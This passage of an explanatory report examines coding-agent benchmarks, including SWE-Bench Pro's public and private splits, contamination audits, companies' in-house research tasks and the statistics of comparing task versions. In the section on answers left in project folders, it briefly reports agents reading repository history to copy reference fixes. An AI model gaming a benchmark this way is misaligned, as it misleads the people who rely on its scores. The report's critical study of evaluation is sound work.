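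A finished task still needs maintenance because its software depends on particular versions of other software, which may stop working on newer machines. Lyu and colleagues lock every package version, and Ding and colleagues excluded projects that had gone more than three years without an update. Locking versions keeps old results reproducible, but agents then work with increasingly outdated tools. A small bespoke program with few dependencies should need less maintenance.

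Faults in the data can last for years. *MLE-bench*, the 2024 collection of Kaggle competitions, uses scripts to split each competition's data into what the agent sees and what is kept for scoring. Brilliantov and colleagues used 30 of its 75 competitions in 2026 and found that four had faulty scripts. In a chemistry competition, the agent didn't get the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle's entrants had. The other three scripts leaked the answers. One copied the outlines that the agent was supposed to draw on kidney images into the test folder. Another left in the log of the receiver that measured the true positions. The third built the test set from training data without removing the labels.

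The benchmark's maintainers had publicly documented all four but left the scripts alone because correcting them would have invalidated earlier leaderboard results. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired their own copy, so those tasks now exist in two versions whose scores can't be compared. They also swapped one competition for another because the replacement had a more permissive licence.

Computing costs help explain the reluctance to start again. Three 24-hour attempts at each of the 75 competitions take 5,400 GPU-hours per agent. One pass through the 19 tasks uses around 1,500 chip-hours if each attempt lasts as long as the average speedrun attempt in Zhao and colleagues' study. The size of the training runs determines these costs, so writing the code from scratch reduces them only if the builder also chooses a smaller problem. Scoring Hume's test takes little computing because it only requires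 counting a simulated chip's cycles.

Replacing the test may be the largest part of maintaining it. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, from August 2024 until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Hume had to replace his hiring test twice before he published any of it, so keeping a test secret doesn't remove the need to replace it.

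Keeping tasks private also adds costs. Cognition doesn't plan to release its FrontierCode tasks, so it has to run other developers' models itself or arrange access for them. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal for training tasks costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other customers.

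## Do private repositories avoid the trade-off?

Most companies' code has never been public, so a test built from it could have the clutter of a real project and still be as new to a model as code written for the test. But the builder has to persuade a company to share its code, and everyone else has to trust scores from a test they can't inspect. The best-known attempt covers ordinary software. For machine learning, the nearest equivalent is AI companies' reports on agents working on the companies' own research.

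### How SWE-Bench Pro is divided

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025).

| Set | Tasks | Source | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public projects with copyleft licences | Code, tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public projects with copyleft licences | The projects' code, but not the tasks |
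| Commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private code | Scores only |

Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version of the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect the legal risk to keep such code out of commercial training data. Scale bought code from early-stage startups for the commercial set.

Like the original SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from past changes to real projects. Deng and colleagues dropped changes of ten lines or fewer. The remaining reference solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. People rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements and any new function names that the tests expect.

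The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's held-out set come from the history of public projects, so the code and fixes are online, and only the descriptions and the choice of changes are private. Scale meant the set as a check on overfitting, which is likely if a model does far better on the public set than on the held-out one. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the held-out results will not appear on the public leaderboards.

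### The gap between public and private scores

Morph, a company that sells coding models, has collected Scale's scores for the public and commercial sets. The scores had not changed when Morph last checked the public board in October 2026. Four models ran in the same harness on both sets. The table gives pass rates in per cent, and the margin on each gap combines Scale's 95% margins for the two scores.

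| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 10.0 ± 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 43.4 | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 44.7 | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 4.8 ± 7.1 |

The newest models have no score on the commercial set. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9% on the public set, but in its developer's own harness. The choice of harness can make a large difference. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% in OpenAI's harness and 41.0% in Scale's.

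Comparisons of older models' public and commercial scores can be badly misleading. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% on the commercial set with its 42.7% on the public one, but the public score comes from runs with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. When Deng and colleagues limited the same model to 50 turns and $2 per task, it solved 17.6% of the public tasks. They give 50 turns as the general maximum but don't state a spending limit for the commercial runs. If the limit was also $2 for those runs, the gap is 8.5 points instead of 33.6.

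So recent models probably do score around ten points lower on private code, and Scale has offered two explanations. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. Scale Labs describes private, unseen code as a more realistic measure of generalization, which suggests that the public scores are partly due to the models having seen the code before. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

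Projects also vary a great deal in difficulty, whoever owns them. On some of the public repositories every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on others some models solved more than half. The comparison is therefore really between 11 projects and 18 others. Suppose that pass rates vary from project to project with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a made-up but plausible figure. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

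15 × √(1/11 + 1/18) ≈ 5.7 points,

and a 95% margin of about 11 points. Two groups of projects picked at random could easily differ by as much as three of the four gaps in the table, even if no model had seen any of the code.

Differences in the written requirements could also produce a gap this large. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and function names from the public tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. If the people who wrote up the startups' tasks knew the code less well, or had less complete records to work from, the commercial scores would be lower for that reason alone.

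A good way to separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty would be to disguise the public repositories, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified, and see whether scores on them fall towards those on the commercial repositories. Nobody has published that experiment for SWE-Bench Pro.

### Answers left in the project folder

Some of the public scores may come from models looking up the fix rather than from memory or skill. According to Morph, an outside user reported in March 2026 that the task environments contained each project's full version history, including the fix. In a trial of 100 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 used the history to find the fix in 21. The trial used mini-swe-agent, the same harness used for all four models in the table above. The harness's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't said which version produced its scores.

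*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific model, describes altering the official environment so that agents couldn't read answers in the history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped the test after finding that some models had copied solutions this way.

Private code has the same weakness, because a startup's repository also records its fixes. If Scale packaged the commercial set the same way, an agent could have looked up answers there too.

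### How exposed is the public part?

OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks for leakage with the same kind of questioning it had used on SWE-bench Verified. It found some leakage but called the cases "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. These results were part of why OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026. It retracted the recommendation on 8 July because of faulty tasks, not leakage, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

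The lower leakage may be due to the licences or to the length of the patches. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines, which a model can easily reproduce exactly. Reproducing 107 lines in four files is much harder, even for a model that has seen them many times. The absence of a verbatim patch is therefore weak evidence that the models hadn't seen the code.

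An audit published in 2026 on the forum of the company Hugging Face looked for the material itself, without questioning any model. The developers of *AgentSeal* checked all 731 public tasks and found:

- 12 tasks (1.6%) whose content overlapped with an index of code that resembles training data;
- 234 tasks (32%) whose gold patch also appeared in some other public repository;
- 148 tasks (20%) whose hidden test code was visible in the original project's public code change.

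The 32% measures availability, and the developers stress that nothing in the audit proves memorization. The audit has no dates for the copies, so some may have appeared after the models' training data ended, and some may come from people running the benchmark. Part of the audit also looks wrong. It lists 76 source repositories as probable members of a large public collection of code, but the public set draws on only 11.

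Even so, the audit points to a weakness in the licence argument. Copies of copyleft code turn up in course projects, mirrors and other people's programs, so a developer who excludes the original project could still train on the copies.

### A secret task in a public repository

*SWE-bench-secret* (Kio, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, used public code but kept its tasks secret from researchers. Kio collected 457 tasks from three popular projects by searching about 80,000 past code changes. Researchers submit an agent to a server, which runs it and returns scores and logs with the projects' names removed. Kio doesn't claim that researchers couldn't guess the projects.

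Kio tested two agents, both using GPT-4o, on 58 of the tasks. SWE-agent solved one (1.72%), compared with 18.33% on public tasks, and AutoCodeRover solved two (3.45%), compared with 19.00%. At 19%, AutoCodeRover would have solved about 11 of the 58, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A lack of memorized fixes is also a poor explanation. The projects were popular and some of the fixes had been online for years, so GPT-4o could have seen many of them in training. All three successes were on tasks from 2024, after the training data of most models at the time ended, and neither agent solved any of the 29 tasks from 2022 and 2023. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern. But 27 of the 29 newest tasks came from one project, and Kio's older tasks all came from the other two, so that project may have been easier. Three successes are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

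The thesis calls its test contamination-free, but that is true only of the task descriptions and the selection. Keeping a task secret prevents developers from tuning an agent on it and keeps its text from spreading. It does not remove what a model has already learned from the repository, including the fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues' unreleased tasks also use public projects, but they are better protected because nobody had made the changes they ask for.

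### AI companies' own research code

The repositories in SWE-Bench Pro are consumer apps, business services and developer tools. Most sizeable private machine-learning codebases belong to AI companies, which also have a constant supply of real requests from their own researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most prominent result of this kind. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that the agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

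OpenAI's researchers had chosen to hand these tasks to agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The tasks are very realistic, since the code, the clutter and the need for the work are all genuine. But they are not a random sample of research work. People tend to delegate what they think an agent can manage, so the 46% probably overstates how well agents would do on all two-to-four-hour research tasks.

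The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Suppose that researchers delegated only two kinds of work, with success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind made up 30% of the tasks, the overall rate would be

0.3 × 79 + 0.7 × 25 ≈ 41%,

and if it made up 60%, the rate would be about 57%, with no change in the agents. Researchers who had learned what agents are good at could raise the rate in this way. They could also lower it by trusting agents with harder work. The doubling since March is too large to dismiss, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it comes from better agents.

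Someone also has to decide what counts as success. In September, OpenAI disclosed that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). A test with a fixed time limit and a hidden scorer avoids that ambiguity only by leaving out the conversation that real work involves.

OpenAI has also used its private code for a fixed test. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have included a test based on pull requests (proposed code changes) by its own employees, as in the card for o3. The test uses the SWE-bench method. Because the tasks stay the same, it compares successive models more fairly than a tally of delegated work does. But it shares SWE-bench's problem that tests written around one particular change may reject other correct solutions.

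### What secrecy doesn't protect

A company may train its own models on its private code. OpenAI's staff use its agents inside its repositories every day, so it would make sense to train the models on that code. An employee's change from before the training cutoff would then be as likely to appear in the training data as an old Django fix. This familiarity does no harm if the score is meant to predict how useful the agent will be inside the company, because the agent will have it at work too. It matters when people use the score to judge how the agent would do in another laboratory's code.

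Private code also relies on public libraries. A laboratory's training program probably uses PyTorch and may contain older public code, like some of the new repositories that Wu and colleagues tested. Keeping a repository private hides the project's own names, layout and decisions, and perhaps an unpublished method, but not the public code it uses.

Each run also reveals some of the code to the model's provider, because an agent that calls a model over the internet sends it every file the agent reads. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A student remembers little of the test and can't easily pass it on, but an AI provider can log each question in full and may later train on it. They conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people.

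Scale's commercial leaderboard lists 14 models from four developers, so all four have probably received parts of the startups' code. To avoid leaking the commercial set, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 classify agents' failures only on the public set, but scoring the models had already required sending them the commercial code. A provider can promise not to retain the data, as METR requires for its private tasks, but the test's owner has to trust the provider to keep that promise.

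An AI company that tests its own model on its own code avoids this leak, because the code never leaves the company. But it can't test a rival's model in the same way without sending the rival its research code. Results like OpenAI's 46% therefore can't be compared with scores for other companies' agents, because no such scores exist for the same tasks.

### Who checks the test?

Truong and colleagues argue that the content of tests in general should be private and the design public. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

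One argument for private content comes from economic models in which an evaluator sets a rule and a person adapts to it. If the person knows the whole rule, they can put effort into satisfying it without improving. Hiding part of the rule, or making it partly random, reduces the benefit of doing so. In one model, people who don't know how much each measure counts spread their effort over all of them. Most of these models favour some secrecy, but the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and openness can be better when people respond by really improving.

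They argue for public design on grounds of trust. An organisation that builds and runs a private test may also sell access or advice to the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to favour paying clients. If outsiders don't know what the test measures, they can't tell whether it is biased. Truong and colleagues give Scale's private leaderboards as an example of strong protection against contamination with some loss of trust. An AI company that reports on its own agents has a more direct conflict of interest, since a high figure can attract customers and investors.

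SWE-Bench Pro comes close to what they recommend, because Scale has published a detailed account of how it built the tasks and keeps the commercial ones private. But a published design guarantees little about the quality of the tasks. Deng and colleagues describe people reviewing every test for relevance, yet OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks to be broken, which it could do only because it had access to them.

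Outside users have found other faults in the same way. Morph lists one task whose instructions require a function to return an empty value but whose test expects "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Another report describes a 60-second time limit that silently marks slow test suites as failures. In September 2026 Scale released a validated public set of 642 tasks. Outsiders cannot check the 276 commercial tasks or OpenAI's employee pull requests for similar faults.

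Independent auditors could catch many of these faults by examining private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Truong and colleagues point to the SAT, where psychometricians check how individual questions perform. The same arrangement would suit tests that hold back only some of their tasks, such as FrontierCS 2. For research code at an AI company, an auditor would need to see the repository, the tasks and enough of the training records to know whether the model was trained on them. Companies usually give outsiders far less access, but without that access a reader can't tell whether a high score on private code comes from skill, from training on that code or from an easy choice of tasks.

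## How could the same task be built both ways and compared?

A public repository is usually larger, messier and better known than a program written for a test, and it often poses a different problem. A test-builder could separate the effects of these differences by building the same task several times and changing one thing at a time. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment for machine-learning work, so the example below is invented, but most of its parts have precedents.

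### One task in four versions

A hypothetical public repository called Lantern trains a small language model on one GPU and has 140 files and 25,000 lines of code. Its batch selector speeds up training by skipping passages the model already predicts well. The program reaches its target loss in 12 minutes with the selector, compared with 20 minutes when the text is in random order. The agent has to write a selector that reaches the target loss in 14 minutes or less. The speedrun tasks of Zhao and colleagues are the closest real equivalent.

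The builder makes four versions each of this task and a few hundred others. The pass rates are invented and are for a single agent.

| Version | Starting code | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lantern with the selector deleted and random order in its place | 60% |
| B | Version A with its names and layout changed | 50% |
| C | A new 600-line program that trains the same model on the same data | 55% |
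| D | Version C grown to 140 files and 25,000 lines, with layered settings, abandoned experiments and outdated comments | 45% |

The instructions, target, time limit and scorer stay the same in every version. The agent starts each version in a fresh session, so it can't carry anything over from another.

### What each gap estimates

A minus B, here 10 points, estimates the effect of repository familiarity, because the two programs do the same thing and B lacks only the familiar appearance. The difference doesn't capture any memory of how the deleted selector worked, because that memory raises both scores.

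C minus D, also 10 points, estimates the effect of size and untidiness, because the model has seen neither program and both pose the same problem. To find out whether size or untidiness matters more, the builder could add a fifth version that is large but tidy.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of untidiness alone. They had agents make a second version of each of six ordinary software repositories, either by degrading clean code or by cleaning up messy code, while keeping its behaviour and approximate size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times each in both the cleaner and messier versions. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the cleaner code and 92.1% in the messier code, though in the cleaner code it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. This suggests that size would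 account for most of a gap between C and D. But scores above 90% left little room for a difference to show, and the study covers only one model.

B minus D, 5 points here, reflects whatever else differs between disguised real code and invented code. It could come partly from a remembered solution that fits Lantern better than it fits the new program, from the visible hole the deletion leaves in B, or from habits of the person or model that wrote D. A gap near zero would support using invented code as a stand-in for real code, although two of these effects could also cancel out.

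Most existing evidence compares something like A with something like C, a well-known public project with a small new program. In this example the difference is

A − C = (A − B) + (B − D) − (C − D) = 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 points.

Familiarity raises the score on A by 10 points and small size raises the score on C by 10, so these effects mostly cancel out when the two versions are compared. A builder who ran only A and C would wrongly conclude that the choice of code hardly matters.

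Knowing the published method helps in all four versions, so none of the gaps measures the effect of that knowledge. Measuring it would require a new problem as well as new code.

### Are the versions equally hard?

The design's most important assumption is that someone who has seen neither version would find them equally hard. If Lantern's new names are more confusing than its old ones, part of A minus B comes from confusion rather than lost familiarity. The same applies to B and D. For C and D, the underlying problem has to be equally hard, so that only size and clutter make a difference.

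The builder can easily check some of this by machine, by putting the known good selector into each version and confirming that it passes, then confirming that random order fails. Trivedi and Schmitt did the equivalent for their pairs. They also included six tasks in places where the two repositories were identical and, as expected, found no difference in pass rate. For a speed task, the builder should also check that the selector saves about the same time in every version. A larger program may take longer to start, which would make the 14-minute limit stricter for D.

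Experts can then read the versions side by side. For each kind of change used to disguise the tasks, Chen and colleagues had reviewers inspect 100 randomly chosen tasks and confirm that the agent still had equivalent information. Reviewers don't always agree, though. In *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two software engineers gave the same label to 126 of 150 rebuilt tasks (84%). Reading can show that two tasks ask for the same thing, but they could still differ in difficulty.

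A direct test would use skilled people. The builder would recruit machine-learning engineers who have never used Lantern, assign each of them at random to one version of a task, and compare how many succeed and how long they take. Nobody should attempt two versions of the same task, because they would learn from the first. Comparing pass rates this way is expensive. To detect a 10-point difference between 60% and 50% with separate groups of people, the builder needs about

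7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384 attempts per version.

At eight hours each, that is more than 3,000 hours per version. A trial with 20 or 30 engineers could rule out only large differences, although completion times would give more information than pass rates alone.

A cheaper check uses a model in place of the newcomer. If Lantern appeared after a model's training cutoff, that model should score about the same on A and B. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of control on 110 recent tasks, but the model solved few of them. Recent tasks that the model solves about half the time would make a better control.

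Two versions of a task can be matched closely. Qi and colleagues rebuilt 900 tasks from past changes to public projects by undoing each change in a more recent copy of the code. Four agents attempted both the original and rebuilt versions, giving 3,600 pairs of results. The agents solved 41.1% of each version, with 186 pairs in which only the original was solved and 186 in which only the rebuilt version was. Both versions use public code from the same project, so the result doesn't show how agents would do on invented code.

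### How many tasks does the comparison need?

As in the test of disguised repositories, only tasks with different results in the two versions carry information about the gap between their pass rates. Let d be the share of such tasks and g the gap. If the agent solves 20% of tasks only in A and 10% only in B, then d is 0.30 and g is 0.10.

With n tasks, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n).

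Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). For that, the true gap has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Squaring 2.8 gives 7.84, and so

n ≈ 7.84 (d − g²) / g².

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the general form of this calculation and warns about a common shortcut, which is to calculate the number of tasks for separate groups and scale it down for pairing. With three of the five standard calculators and formulas Kotawala checked, this shortcut gives half the necessary number of tasks.

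With d = 0.30, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 227 tasks. Detecting the 5-point gap between B and D takes about 933.

A value of 0.30 for d seems reasonable for SWE-bench. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) simulated comparisons between agents on 48 SWE-bench tasks, based on how often real agents had disagreed. Two agents had to differ by 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives about 21 points for 48 tasks and d = 0.30. On 45 tasks from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, the simulated figure was 24.9 points.

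Results on two versions of one task could differ less often than results from two agents. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the share of results that differed (d) was only 10.3%. With d = 0.10, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 306 tasks instead of 933, so the builder should measure d in a pilot before deciding how many tasks to make.

Several things push the number up:

- The builder wants to test three gaps. Dividing the 5% error rate among them raises 227 to about 304.
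- Tasks from one repository tend to succeed or fail together, so eight tasks from Lantern tell the builder less than eight from different projects. If the results within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, groups of eight require 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many tasks.
- With very few tasks, even a one-sided result may not be enough. Srinivasan and Menzies point out that an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. On 48 tasks, that is a gap of 12.5 points.

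Two benchmarks of research code, FrontierCS 2 and DeltaML-Bench, have 48 tasks each. Building and comparing all four versions of every task in either benchmark would reveal only very large effects.

### How much do repeated runs help?

Some disagreements between versions come only from run-to-run variation. *WatchPoint (2026)* reports that when the same model ran twice on 980 web-development tasks, with its sampling set to be as predictable as possible, the result still changed on 11.5% of the tasks. Qi and colleagues' two versions disagreed slightly less often than that, so chance could explain nearly all of their disagreement.

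Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance into a part from real differences between tasks and a part from chance on each run. Averaging K runs divides the chance part by K and leaves the task part unchanged. If chance accounts for 0.115 of the variance in this example, as in WatchPoint, the smallest detectable gaps for d = 0.30, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Number of tasks | One run per version | Five runs per version | Unlimited runs |
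|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| 48 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| 140 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 227 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 933 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats, and no number of repeats makes 48 tasks enough to detect a 10-point gap.

Repeating runs also takes more computing than adding tasks. With three runs per version, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 167 tasks instead of 227, but comparing two versions takes 1,002 runs instead of 454. Repeats can still be worthwhile when building a task in four versions costs far more than running an agent on it.

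Chance probably matters more in work on training speed. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization (2026)*, agents made three attempts at each of 65 tasks. Depending on the agent, 23–51% of the tasks had both a zero and a positive score. If each task has a fixed chance of success, two runs by the same agent would differ on 15–34% of tasks. At the upper end, d would exceed 0.30 even if the two versions were identical, so repeating runs would help more than the table suggests.

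Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recommend a number of runs that looks more optimistic. They ran several agents ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and estimate that nine runs per agent will detect a 2-point improvement. But their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it shows only whether one agent is better on those tasks. An estimate of how familiarity affects research tasks in general also has to account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which repeated runs can't reduce.

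The builder can learn more from each run by scoring the time saved instead of a pass or fail. The same formula works with the variance of the time differences in place of d − g², but timing adds its own noise. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on how much they speed up 32 scientific programs. Rescoring the same submissions moved an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points, and the standard deviation across separate runs was 2.5 points for one agent and 4.4 for another. The benchmark also scored the unmodified programs, which should show no speedup, and one appeared to be about 8% slower than its baseline.

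### Noise from computing resources

Differences in the computers that run the test can also create a gap in scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and changed only the processor and memory limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

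As the limits rose to about three times the recommended amounts, failures caused by the system fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let agents use new approaches, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost 4 points. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and the score there rose by only 1.54 points when Anthropic gave agents five times as much.

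This matters especially for C and D. D's larger program needs more memory to install and test, so a limit that never affects C could stop some runs on D, and the builder would mistake the crashes for an effect of size. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a certain amount of memory and stopping it only at a higher limit, with the two close enough that scores at either one are about the same. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured this. Running the four versions at the same time on the same kind of machine would spread such effects evenly across them.

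For a training-speed task, the result also depends directly on the hardware. Zhao and colleagues reran every human speedrun record on their own machines before comparing agents with those records. Lantern's builder should do the same with the original selector and the random-order program.

### Which version for which purpose?

For ranking models, C is usually the best choice. No model has seen it, whereas A favours the models that know Lantern best. C is also the cheapest to build and run, so the builder can afford enough tasks to separate models that perform similarly. Small tests often can't do this. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 agent runs on 48 SWE-bench tasks and couldn't separate 40% of the pairs. The leading run cost $171 and scored 14.6 points higher than one that cost $34, but 48 tasks were too few to show that the difference was real.

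The ranking on C may not hold in large codebases. Chen and colleagues' disguise hurt GPT-5.4-mini more than DeepSeek, which explored more, and codebase size could also affect models unequally. Running the top few models on D as well would show whether their order changes.

Tracking progress over several years requires tasks that stay the same and stay unfamiliar to the models. A private set of C tasks works as long as scores on it have room to rise. Rerunning an old model in each round would help, because a change in its score would reveal a change in the hardware or the harness. A builder with only public repositories can use B and disguise the repositories differently for each new model, which Chen and colleagues' software can do by changing a random seed. Running A alongside B would show how much of the apparent progress comes from growing familiarity. Scores on B could still rise as models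 are trained on more text about the published methods.

Which version best shows whether a system could do real research work depends on where the system would work. A company's private training code is large and unfamiliar, so D is closest to it, though a real private repository is better if the builder can get one. If the work is on a public library that models already know, A is more realistic. D is useful only to the extent that it resembles real code. If B minus D is large, the builder should find out why before using the score on D to predict how an agent would do in a laboratory.
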